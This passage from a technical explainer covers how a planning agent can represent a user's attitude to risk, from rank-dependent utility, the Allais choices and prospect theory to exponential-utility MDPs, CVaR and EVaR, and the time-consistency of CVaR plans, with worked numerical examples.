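The function r never decreases, and it leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) uses r(p) = p² as an example of a risk-avoidant function. It turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.25, so in an even gamble the worse result gets three times the weight of the better one. Since r now represents the user's attitude to risk, u can go back to measuring how much the user values outcomes.

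A user who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² refuses the even bet to win $110 or lose $100, because −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5. But they accept an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning anything over $6,000, so they avoid the absurd result in Rabin's argument.

A curved utility function and a risk function can give the same answer for an even chance of 100 or nothing. For a user with utility √x, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the utility of a sure 25. For a user with linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. Both users would therefore take a sure 40 over the gamble. They also agree about every other gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing, since its certainty equivalent is p²X for both. An agent can't tell the two users apart by asking only about gambles of this kind.

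The agent could tell the two users apart by adding 100 to every outcome, so that the gamble pays 200 or 100. For the first user, whose utility is √x, the expected utility is 0.5 × (14.14 + 10) = 12.07, equivalent to a sure 145.7. For the second user, who has the risk function, the gamble is worth 100 + 0.25 × 100 = 125. If the agent offers a sure 140 as the alternative, the first user takes the gamble and the second takes the 140. The square root flattens out as amounts grow, so the first user is less worried about the same spread when they are better off, while the second user's caution depends only on the gap between the results.

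Even this question does not distinguish between every pair of candidates. The table also includes an exponential utility function, 1 − e^(−0.0244x), whose Arrow–Pratt coefficient is the same at every amount.

| Representation | 100 or 0 | 200 or 100 | 1,000 or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility √x | 25 | 145.7 | 250 |
| Linear utility, r(p) = p² | 25 | 125 | 250 |
| Exponential utility | 25 | 125 | about 28 |

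The agent needs both new questions to tell which user has the risk function. Suppose that adding an amount to every outcome always raises a risk-averse user's certainty equivalent by that amount, and that multiplying every outcome by a factor always multiplies the certainty equivalent by that factor. No utility function alone can fit these answers, because only a linear one has both properties, and it would make the user risk-neutral.

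Clatterbuck and colleagues describe another theory, by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson, in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is rather than on its rank within the gamble. With Bottomley and Williamson's example weights, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 19, and an even chance of 1,000 or nothing is worth about 131. The second value is less than ten times the first because, in this theory, people become more cautious as the stakes rise.

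### The Allais choices

The best-known evidence that risk attitudes involve something beyond a utility function is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and the gambles pay as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
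| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four gambles each depend on one ticket drawn at random from 100. A pays $1 million on the first 89 tickets, $5 million on the next ten and nothing on the last, while B pays $1 million on every ticket. C and D pay nothing on the first 89 tickets. On the remaining 11, C pays the same as A, and D the same as B. People tend to prefer B to A, because B gives them a million for certain, and C to D, where they will probably win nothing either way. If the utility of nothing is 0, that of $1 million is 1 and that of $5 million is v, then preferring B to A means that 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring C to D means that 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1. No utility function over money can satisfy both. The choices break the independence axiom, because the two pairs differ only on the first 89 tickets, where both options in each pair pay the same.

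REU can allow both preferences. With r(p) = p², both hold only if v is between 1.21 and 2.99. Square root utility gives v = 2.24, which is within this range. Linear utility gives v = 5, and a user with linear utility and the same r would choose A. So an agent may need both a curved utility function and a risk function to represent one person.

Defenders of expected utility can redescribe the outcomes, a suggestion that Mogensen traces to Howard Raiffa. Someone who draws ticket 100 after choosing A has given up a certain million and may regret it bitterly, whereas someone who draws it after choosing C expected to win nothing anyway. If "nothing with regret" and "nothing" have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But if a theorist can always add a feeling to an outcome, no set of choices could count against the theory. An agent would also have to predict when its user will feel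 regret.

Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley keep the outcomes as they are and assign utilities to chances as well. In their theory, a person can value a 50% chance of a prize at less than half the value of the prize. The way a chance's value changes with its size expresses the person's risk attitude, and the Allais preferences become consistent with maximising expected utility in this wider sense. Paul Weirich instead gives an option's riskiness its own utility and adds that utility to the expected utility of the outcomes.

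Savage made the usual choices when Allais first presented them to him, but after working through the lottery tickets he decided that one of his answers had been a mistake. He regarded the axioms as rules that a person would want to follow on reflection, so in his view a hasty answer does not refute them. Challenging this view requires finding people who understand the axiom and still stand by their choices. Moscati and Zappia describe how Ellsberg did this with bets on unknown probabilities. Some of the theorists he asked felt guilty and corrected their choices, but others, including Savage, stood by theirs. An agent could show its user the table of tickets and ask whether they want to keep both answers.

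In 2017, Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg questioned whether REU captures the Allais preferences. Buchak's theory is about final outcomes, and a million dollars is not one, since the winner's life could still go well or badly. When they treated each prize as a range of possible futures, Buchak's own example of a risk-averse person became risk-seeking on one natural way of setting up the gambles. The objection matters for an AI agent because someone has to decide what the agent treats as a final outcome. A planner that stops at "caught the whole party" treats catching the slow train as certain to produce a result worth 40. If it also modelled how enjoyable the party might be, the slow train would be a gamble too, and the same risk function could rank the trains differently.

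### Prospect theory

All these theories are meant, at least in part, to describe how a reasonable person could choose. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose. It models a person as judging an option by the sum of w(p) × v(x) over its possible outcomes, where w distorts the probability p and v gives the value of x, a gain or loss from a reference point, often what the person has now. Losses count for more than gains of the same size.

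Clatterbuck and colleagues report an experiment in which people were indifferent between nothing and a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. This is risk-averse, since the gamble's expected value is 30. The same people were indifferent between losing 100 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 200, which is risk-seeking, since the gamble's expected loss is 160. In another experiment, an epidemic was expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

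A good prediction of this kind would be a poor standard for an agent, because the agent would treat the same 600 people differently depending on how someone had worded the options. But prospect theory does help an agent interpret a user's answers. Suppose a user's utility for gains is √x and the agent says, "You have 100, and you can now gamble for another 100." If the user thinks of the first 100 as already theirs, they value the gamble at 25 on top of it, or 125 in total. The agent would wrongly conclude that the user has linear utility and a risk function.

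### Where to store the attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues want an agent to model utilities and risk attitudes separately. In their example, Kate and Tate both book a mediocre restaurant instead of trying a fashionable one that doesn't take reservations. Kate doesn't want to risk going without dinner, while Tate is risk-neutral but dislikes the fashionable restaurant's food. If that restaurant starts taking reservations, Kate should go there and Tate should not. An agent that had recorded Kate's choice as a low utility for the fashionable restaurant would get this wrong. A vNM function from the standard gamble would get it right, because it would still rank that restaurant first for Kate. The example therefore counts more against a careless way of fitting utilities than against expected utility itself.

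Storing the risk attitude separately has a clearer advantage when the agent moves to a new kind of choice. A utility curve over dollars contains no information about hours at a party, but a risk function applies to probabilities, so an agent could learn it from a user's investments and use it to choose a train. Mogensen notes that Buchak tentatively assumes one risk function for all of a person's decisions. Alaoui and Penta's α could also carry over, and they think risk attitudes in one domain often fail to predict those in another partly because α gets mixed with the value of money. Either way, the designer is assuming the user is equally cautious about money and travel, which the agent would have to check.

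Assigning utilities to chances is the most flexible way to represent the user's risk attitude, but it needs the most data. A designer who knows what a 50% chance of the whole party is worth to a user cannot work out what a 34% chance is worth without assuming how the value changes with the probability.

The designer also has to avoid counting the same risk attitude twice. Suppose an agent learns that its user's certainty equivalent for the 100-or-nothing gamble is 25, and fits the utility function √x. If the designer then adds r(p) = p² because the user seems cautious, the gamble's utility falls to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is equivalent to a sure 6.25. The agent would then accept a sure 10 instead of a gamble that its user values at 25.

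## How is a risk attitude written into a planner's objective?

The classical planner maximises expected return, so the easiest way to make it cautious would be to change only the rewards. This works for the Berlin trip. If the user's utility is √x, the designer can replace the scores of 100, 40 and 0 with their square roots, 10, 6.3 and 0. The fast train then has an expected return of 5, so the planner picks the slow train.

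It works because the trip gives only one reward, at the end. In most MDPs, rewards arrive over several steps, and the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. If the designer takes the square root of every reward, four rewards of 25 count for 4 × 5 = 20, while a single reward of 300 counts for 17.3. The planner would choose the four rewards, which total 100, over the single reward of 300, although neither option involves any risk.

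### What rewards cannot express

Choosing different rewards does not help, because an expected sum does not depend on correlations between the results of different steps. Suppose an agent makes two investments for its user, and each pays 50 or nothing with equal probability. In one plan they succeed or fail together, so the total is 100 or nothing. In another, the second succeeds exactly when the first fails, so the total is always 50. If the designer assigns a reward of a to a payoff of 50 and b to a payoff of nothing, both plans have an expected return of a + b. A risk-averse user prefers the second plan, but the planner is indifferent for any a and b, unless the reward for the second investment can depend on the result of the first.

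In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that if two such reward functions rank all runs in the same order, the return of one is a positive affine transformation of the return of the other, so both give the same preferences between gambles. A designer therefore cannot change the risk attitude by changing these rewards without also changing the ranking of runs. In particular, no Markovian reward produces a return equal to the square root, the logarithm or the exponential utility of another reward's return.

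The theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including sequences that cannot occur in a given environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped MDPs, where only one path leads to each state. The Berlin trip has this shape, which is why the square roots worked. But to use the exception, the designer must know the environment in detail, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour in a different environment.

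Skalse and Abate also require the rewards to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. Any given fixed rule is the best policy under some Markovian reward, but a designer could write that reward down only after working out the rule. The theorem is therefore a small obstacle for a planner that solves one short trip exactly, but a large one for an agent that learns a reward from its user's feedback and applies it to many kinds of task.

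### Exponential utility

A designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change how the planner combines them. Howard and Matheson did this in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), assuming a constant attitude to risk. This means exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−βx), where a larger β stands for greater risk aversion. Its advantage is that the exponential of a sum is a product:

e^(−β(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)) = e^(−βr₁) × e^(−βr₂) × e^(−βr₃).

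The rewards the user has already collected multiply the utility of every remaining option by the same positive number. This cannot change which option is best, so the planner does not need to track them.

The certainty equivalent of a return X under this utility is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], known as the entropic risk measure. Let V(s) be the highest certainty equivalent that the planner can achieve from state s onwards. By definition, the expected value of exp(−β × later rewards) from the next state s′ is exp(−βV(s′)). The planner can therefore replace everything that may happen after s′ with the single number V(s′), and work backwards:

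V(s) = max over actions of −(1/β) ln E[exp(−β(r + V(s′)))].

This is the Bellman equation with a cautious average in place of the ordinary one. In the Berlin trip, V is 100 at Mannheim in time and 0 at Mannheim too late. With β = 0.01, the fast train from Karlsruhe is worth

−100 × ln(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × e^0) = −100 × ln 0.684 = 38.0,

so the planner takes the sure 40. With β = 0.005, the fast train is worth 43.8, and the planner takes the gamble. The choice switches at a β of about 0.0082. As β approaches zero, the value of the gamble approaches its average of 50, and as β grows, it approaches the worst result, which is 0.

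Despite its convenience, this objective can make the planner too cautious. At β = 0.01, an even chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most ln 2 / β = 69.3, so the planner would take a sure 70 over an even chance of a million. If the user faces the choice between 40 and the gamble a hundred times, the planner takes the 40 every time and ends up with 4,000. Gambling every time would yield 5,000 on average, with a probability of under 2% of ending up with less than 4,000, and few people would want an agent to turn that down for them.

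The parameter β also depends on the unit of reward. If the designer switches from euros to cents, β has to shrink by a factor of 100 to represent the same risk attitude. Marthe and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on entropic risk measures, describe β as hard to interpret and note that practitioners often prefer other risk measures for this reason.

### Carrying the running total

With most utility functions, the planner has to track what the user has collected so far, because the right action depends on it even if nothing else about the situation has changed. The user with utility √x, for example, takes the sure 40 when they have nothing but prefers the gamble when they already have 100.

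The remedy is to make the running total part of the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, show that this turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. Let Vₙ(s, y) be the highest expected utility from state s with n steps left and a total of y so far. Then

V₀(s, y) = u(y),

Vₙ(s, y) = max over actions of E[Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r)].

No step pays anything in this new MDP. The planner adds each reward to y and applies the utility function once, at the end.

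Suppose a coin flip first gives the √x user 100 or nothing, and the agent then chooses between the sure 40 and the gamble. An agent that tracks the running total gambles after a win and takes the 40 after a loss, a policy with a certainty equivalent of 84.6. An agent that doesn't track the total has to make the same choice in both cases, so the best it can do is always take the 40, which has a certainty equivalent of 82.4.

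Bäuerle and Rieder also analyze a game in which a player repeatedly stakes money at even odds. If the chance of winning is 60%, a player with logarithmic utility stakes 20% of their wealth each time. A player with exponential utility and β = 0.01 who can borrow stakes about 20 each time, whether they own 100 or 10,000. The two stakes are almost identical when the player owns 100, so an agent that has seen its user bet only at that wealth could not tell which rule to follow once the user is richer.

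The larger state space makes planning slower. If each of ten steps gives a reward that is a whole number from 0 to 100, the total can take 1,001 values, and the planner may have to solve each state separately for each value. If the rewards can take any value, the planner has to round the total.

### What working backwards can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which objectives a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards without a running total. They assume a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Such an objective must have two properties:

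- If it ranks one distribution of returns above another, it must not reverse the order when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. This is essentially the independence axiom.
- Adding the same amount to every return must not reverse a preference.

For continuous objectives, the first property implies expected utility, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Adding the second property leaves only linear and exponential utility functions. The √x user's objective lacks the second property, because having another 100 reverses their choice. An objective with linear utility and Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² has the second property but not the first. So neither way of representing this caution fits the simple recursion.

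The theorem also applies to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action, where standard methods estimate only the average. In the coin example, a planner could have the full distribution for both second-step options but no record of whether the user had already won 100.

The full distribution is more useful for evaluating a policy than for choosing one. Once the policy is fixed, the planner can estimate its CVaR, or the expectation of any reasonably smooth utility function, from a limited number of stored quantiles. Marthe and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of these estimates. The bound shrinks as the planner stores more quantiles and, for CVaR, grows with the square of the number of steps.

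They also mention experiments in which agents trained on risk-weighted objectives learned faster or achieved a better average return, probably because the objective changed how the agents explored. A risk measure in the training code is therefore weak evidence that the finished agent has that risk attitude.

### Variance and the worst results

Many designers start from a measure of risk rather than from a utility function. Four common objectives, for a return X, are:

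| Objective | Formula | What counts | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | E[X] − c × Var(X) | The average, and the spread in both directions | Can reject an option that cannot lose |
| Value at risk (VaR) at level α | The smallest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ α | The result at the edge of the worst share α | Ignores how bad the results below that edge are |
| CVaR at level α | The average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α | The average of the worst share α | Ignores differences among better results, and is hard to optimise in an MDP |
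| Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α | The highest value, over all β > 0, of −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)] + (1/β) ln α | All results, with the most weight on bad ones | Can be much stricter than CVaR at the same level |

The mean-variance objective, which goes back to Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment, scores an option as its mean outcome minus c times its variance. Suppose c = 0.05 and someone offers the user a free 50% chance of winning 100. The mean is 50 and the variance is 2,500, so the offer scores 50 − 0.05 × 2,500 = −75. Doing nothing scores 0, so the planner declines the offer. This violates first-order stochastic dominance, because accepting can't leave the user worse off and may leave them 100 better off.

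With a smaller c, the same problem appears at larger prizes. At c = 0.005 the gamble scores 37.5, which looks sensible. But if the agent could add a one-in-a-hundred chance of a further 1,000 to the sure 40, the score would fall from 40 to 0.5. The large prize raises the variance to 9,900, and the formula penalises outcomes above the mean as heavily as those equally far below it.

Mean-variance is still a fair approximation when little is at stake. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that the entropic risk measure is approximately E[X] − (β/2) × Var(X) when β is small. At β = 0.01 this gives 37.5 for the gamble, close to the exact 38.0. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to c = 0.05, it gives −75, while the exact value is 6.9.

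VaR is the quantile used earlier to plan with ordinal rewards, with α in place of τ. It ignores how bad the outcomes below that quantile are, which can discourage diversification. For example, two borrowers might each have an independent 4% chance of defaulting. If the agent lends 200 to one of them, the chance of a loss is only 4%, so VaR at the 5% level is zero. If it lends 100 to each, the chance of at least one default is 7.8%, and VaR is a loss of 100. A planner minimizing VaR would therefore lend everything to one borrower. CVaR avoids this because it averages over all of the worst 5% of cases, including the 4% in which the single borrower defaults on 200.

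EVaR builds on the entropic risk measure but removes its dependence on the unit of reward, so doubling every return doubles the EVaR. Its level α is also easier than β to relate to VaR and CVaR. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) computes EVaR by solving the exponential-utility problem for many values of β and choosing the best result. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that an earlier shortcut for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy.

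The three tail measures can differ widely at the same level. At α = 0.9, the gamble has a VaR of 100, a CVaR of 44.4 and an EVaR of 27.5, so a planner that uses VaR or CVaR takes the gamble, and one that uses EVaR takes the sure 40. EVaR never exceeds CVaR, and Marthe and colleagues use it as an approximation to CVaR that is easier to optimise. They expect the two to be closer when the return can take many values, so a coin flip, with only two, is an unfavourable case. Authors who measure losses instead of returns reverse the signs, and may call the worst 5% of results level 0.95.

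Here, all four objectives apply to the total return. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (Xia and Glynn, 2022) instead applies CVaR to the cost in each period. Xia and Glynn do this because some investors cannot tolerate large swings along the way, even when the final result varies little. An agent planning for such a user would overlook these swings if it considered only the total return.

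### Discounting makes caution fade

The recursion for exponential utility did not include discounting. A discount factor γ shrinks the stakes of distant gambles, and an exponential-utility planner is almost risk-neutral about small stakes. Hau and colleagues show that the planner in effect uses a risk-aversion coefficient of βγ^t for a decision t steps ahead.

Suppose β = 0.01, γ = 0.9, and the agent will face the choice between 40 and the gamble at every step. Its effective β is 0.01 now, 0.009 at the next step and 0.0081 at the one after. It prefers the gamble once its effective β falls below about 0.0082, so it plans to take the 40 twice and gamble from then on. The plan switches even though nothing about the user has changed, and the designer may not have intended this. If the agent replans at the third step with β = 0.01, it takes the 40 instead, so the plan is not time-consistent.

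Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that the best policy under this objective may have to change over time. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz retell one of his examples, with β = 1 and a discount factor of one half. At every other step, the agent chooses between two gambles. After discounting within each round, the first gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second gives 1 with probability 90% and 5 with probability 10%. The best plan takes the second, safer gamble once, then the first one every time after that.

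One way to keep the caution constant is to compute the certainty equivalent at each step with the same β and discount that:

V(s) = max over actions of r + γ × (−(1/β) ln E[exp(−βV(s′))]).

In Jaquette's example, this planner takes the safer gamble every time. But V is no longer the certainty equivalent of the total discounted return, so the designer can't read it as the sure amount the user would accept in exchange for the whole plan.

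If the task is bound to end eventually, the designer can also drop discounting. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that a policy that stays the same over time is then optimal for both the entropic risk measure and EVaR, provided the values remain finite. They also warn against the common interpretation of the discount factor as the probability that the process continues. The two are interchangeable for a risk-neutral planner but not for a cautious one, because ending early is itself a risk. With a discount factor of one half, a certain 100 at the next step is worth 50 now. If one half is instead the probability of reaching that step, the planner faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth 38.0 at β = 0.01. A planner offered a sure 40 now would therefore wait under the first interpretation but take the 40 under the second.

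### Methods that cover several objectives

Recent research has looked for algorithms that do not have to be redesigned for each measure of risk. Much of it uses the optimised certainty equivalent, which Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle developed:

OCE(X) = max over η of η + E[u(X − η)].

Here the user takes a sure amount η in advance, and the utility function u applies to the remaining surplus or shortfall. An exponential u gives the entropic risk measure. A u that penalises only shortfalls, at a rate of 1/α, gives CVaR. A quadratic u gives mean-variance as long as the returns do not spread too widely. For a fixed η, the planner can solve an expected-utility problem by keeping a running total. It then searches for the best η.

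*Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) applies this framework to offline learning, in which an agent learns only from existing records. Most earlier offline studies dealt with a single risk measure, and none had guarantees for the general case. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs to learn, and *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) adds constraints. Designers can therefore increasingly choose an objective to suit the user rather than to suit the algorithm.

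Spectral objectives, another family, average the quantiles of the return and give more weight to the worse ones. CVaR is a simple case, with equal weight on the worst share and none on the rest. Buchak's theory with linear utility and r(p) = p² is another, in which the weight falls steadily from 2 for the worst results to 0 for the best. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) describes a two-level method for these objectives too, with an outer search and an ordinary planning problem inside it. The paper adds that the available models reflect different theories of decision, and that there is no established way to choose among them.

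Marthe and colleagues (2025) instead keep exponential utility because it is easy to plan with. As β changes, the best policy switches only at a finite number of breakpoints. Their algorithm finds these breakpoints and lists every policy that is best for some β. The designer can then pick the policy on the list with the highest CVaR or VaR, or the one most likely to reach a given target. The list may omit the true optimum for these objectives, which may depend on the running total. For the Berlin trip, the list contains only two policies for a user who is not risk-seeking: the fast train with the Hanover backup for β below 0.0082, and the slow train for β above it.

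## How is a CVaR plan computed, and does it hold up as events unfold?

CVaR at level α, the average of the worst fraction α of returns, is easy to explain to a user. An agent can ask the user whether to judge plans by the worst half of their returns or the worst tenth. Finding the plan with the highest CVaR is harder, because which runs fall in the worst fraction depends on everything the agent will do later.

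Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a formula that gets around this. For a return X,

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of b − (1/α) E[(b − X)⁺],

where b is a target and (b − X)⁺ is the shortfall, the amount by which X misses the target, or zero if X reaches it. Raising b by 1 adds 1 to the first term, but it also adds 1 to the shortfall in every run that ends below the target, which costs P(X < b)/α. It therefore pays to raise b until a share α of the runs falls short, which makes the best target the VaR at level α. For the gamble between 100 and nothing at α = 0.9, the best target is 100, and the formula gives 100 − 50/0.9 = 44.4.

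### The algorithm

The planner now has to choose both a target and a policy. Both choices maximise the same quantity, so it can make them in either order. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, fix the target first and add the remaining target t to the state. If Wₙ(s, t) is the lowest expected shortfall the planner can achieve from state s with n steps left, then

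W₀(s, t) = max(t, 0),

Wₙ(s, t) = min over actions of E[Wₙ₋₁(s′, t − r)].

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a target b.
2. Work backwards through the recursion to find the action with the lowest expected shortfall for every state and remaining target.
3. Divide the expected shortfall at the start by α and subtract the result from b. This is the target's score.
4. Repeat with other targets and keep the one with the highest score.
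5. Follow the policy for that target, subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives.

With a discount factor γ, the remaining target after a reward is (t − r)/γ, and the planner multiplies the later shortfall by γ.

Suppose α = 0.5 and the plan starts with a coin toss. If it lands heads, the user gets 100 and the plan ends. If it lands tails, the next step is the familiar choice between a sure 40 and a 50% chance of 100.

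| Target b | Shortfall after tails with the sure 40 | Expected shortfall after tails with the gamble | Lowest expected shortfall at the start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 120 | 80 | 70 | 45 | 30 |

The best target is 100, and the best plan is to gamble after tails. This plan gives the user 100 in three runs out of four and nothing in the fourth, so the worst half of the runs is split equally between 0 and 100 and averages 50. If the agent plans to take the 40 instead, the worst half is all the runs with tails, which average 40.

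The score stays at 40 for every target from 40 to 80 before it rises again, so a search that only climbs uphill could stop at 40 and miss the best plan. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the outer search can have this kind of difficulty, and that the planner must solve a whole MDP for each target. For any fixed policy, the score peaks at one of the returns that policy can produce, so when there are few possible returns, the planner can try only those, which are 0, 40 and 100 in the coin example. Miller and Yang (2015), in *Optimal Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk in Continuous Time*, search for the target by gradient descent instead. When costs arise only at the end, their method does not need to add the target to the state. They also give conditions under which the outer problem has no false peaks or plateaus.

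Bäuerle and Ott test their algorithm on a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning, and can bet any part of the current total in each. If the gambler maximizes the average of the worst 88% of results, the best policy is to bet everything every time, which ends in either 160 units or nothing. If only the worst 2.5% count, the best policy is never to bet. If the worst 51% count, the best policy averages about 12 units over those results, while betting everything would leave the gambler with nothing in all of them.

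### The reversal

Suppose the coin lands on tails and the agent checks its plan using the same measure. The worst half of the gamble's results is now all zeros, so the gamble scores 0 and the sure option scores 40. The agent abandons the gamble it had planned, even though the odds, the payoffs and α have not changed.

Before the toss, the worst half of the runs consists of those with tails, because no result after tails can beat the 100 from heads. CVaR at α = 0.5 is therefore the plain average of the tails runs, and the agent prefers the gamble, which averages 50, to the 40. After tails, the agent looks at the worst half of the remaining runs, which is only the worst quarter of the original runs. The same α is now stricter in effect, so the agent switches to the 40. This reversal happens at any α between about 0.42 and 0.83. Below that range the agent prefers the 40 both before and after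 the toss, and above it the agent prefers the gamble both times.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a plan time-consistent if it is still optimal when the problem is solved again at a later stage. Plans that maximize expected return are time-consistent because the average of the branches' averages is the overall average. Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, point out that CVaRs do not combine this way. If the agent plans to gamble, the branches have CVaRs of 100 and 0. The CVaR of those two numbers is 0, but the CVaR of the whole plan is 50.

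### Three ways to apply CVaR over time

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, compare three versions of CVaR for decisions made in sequence. A precommitted agent evaluates the total return from the starting point and keeps to that plan. An agent using what they call fixed CVaR re-applies the measure, with the same α, to the whole distribution of what lies ahead at every step. A nested agent works backwards and replaces each later stage with its CVaR before evaluating the stage that precedes it:

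V(s) = max over actions of CVaR_α(r + V(s′)).

Suppose the agent may also decline the toss and take a sure 45 for the user. The three versions then behave as follows.

| Version | Score for tossing, then gambling | Score for tossing, then taking 40 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 50 | 40 | Tosses, and gambles after tails |
| Re-applied | 50 | 40 | Tosses, and takes the 40 after tails |
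| Nested | 0 | 40 | Takes the 45 |

The re-applied agent gives up 45 for a plan that it does not carry out. Instead, it tosses and then takes the 40, the course of action it ranked last at the start. It can avoid this by predicting its own later choice, which would lead it to score the toss at 40 and take the 45. Miller and Yang describe this approach as a game against one's future self. The agent no longer relies on a plan it will abandon, but it also gives up the plan with the highest score.

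Precommitment requires the agent to adjust α as events unfold. After tails, α becomes 1, so the agent maximises the average. Good luck usually lowers α. Gagne and Dayan give an example in which each step carries a 5% risk of losing everything, and a starting level of 0.3 falls to about 0.26 after one safe step and 0.22 after two. The runs that have already failed make up part of the bad tail, so a smaller share of the surviving runs belongs to it. In a simulated walk past a lava pit, the precommitted agent takes more risk early on and, if it survives, then keeps further away from the pit. A user watching it could easily think that it had become more cautious for no reason.

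Precommitment suits a user who cares about the final total and is willing to be held to an earlier decision, such as someone saving for a deposit on a house. Because of how CVaR is defined, however, the plan gives no extra value to returns above its target. If the user had won 100 on the toss and the agent could then secure another 40 for free, taking the 40 and ignoring it would score the same under the plan with a target of 100. The designer therefore needs a tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the option with the higher expected return.

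Re-applying the measure suits a user who keeps control and judges every decision by what can still happen. Such a user may well be pleased when the agent takes the 40 after tails. But they should not rely on the score of 50 they saw before the toss, because the agent was never going to achieve it.

The nested version comes from Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2010), which derives Bellman-style equations for measures of this kind. The agent doesn't have to keep a running total or adjust α, which helps explain why the nested form is very popular in applications, according to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz. It suits a user who wants the same caution at every stage and would rather know from the start that the agent will take the 40.

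But nested CVaR becomes more cautious as the number of steps grows. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, each step gives +1 with probability 90% and −1 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the nested value is −1 for one step and −4 for four, although a total of −4 occurs only once in 10,000 runs. The CVaR of the four-step total at the same α is about +0.9. In the example with a 5% risk of losing everything, a nested agent at α = 0.1 acts as if the risk were 50% at every step. Modeling a journey in smaller steps could therefore make the agent much more cautious than the designer intended.

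Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) help explain the difference in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. They interpret CVaR as the worst average result an opponent could cause by distorting the probabilities along a run, without making any run more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 0.5, the opponent can double the chance of tails or the chance of losing the gamble, but not both. Either way, the plan to gamble is worth 50 on average. The nested measure lets the opponent double the bad chance at every step, so both tails and the loss become certain and the plan is worth 0. Nested CVaR may therefore also suit a user who distrusts the agent's probabilities at each stage separately. Samuelson and Yang caution that such composed measures are harder to interpret in practice, and a user who asks for "the worst half of the results" probably doesn't mean nested CVaR.

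The three versions are equivalent for any single gamble, so an agent that has learned its user's α from one-off choices still can't determine which version to use for a plan with several steps.

### The Chow decomposition and its correction

The remaining target can take any value, which makes the method of Bäuerle and Ott slow. Chow and colleagues proposed that the planner track the current risk level instead, since that always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a result by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which splits the CVaR of a fixed policy among the possible next states:

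CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξ(s′) × CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(X from s′)].

Here ξ gives each next state a weight between 0 and 1/α, with an average of 1. The imagined opponent chooses these weights to divide the bad tail among the next states. If the agent plans to gamble after tails, the opponent can give tails a weight of 2 and heads a weight of 0. The level after tails is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the precommitted agent's adjusted α.

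To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the agent choose the best action for each state and level inside this minimum. They presented proofs that the method was optimal and that a single computation gave the best policy for every starting α. In their experiments, the method planned paths across a grid with thousands of states. Other researchers built on it for several years, including for motion planning in automated vehicles.

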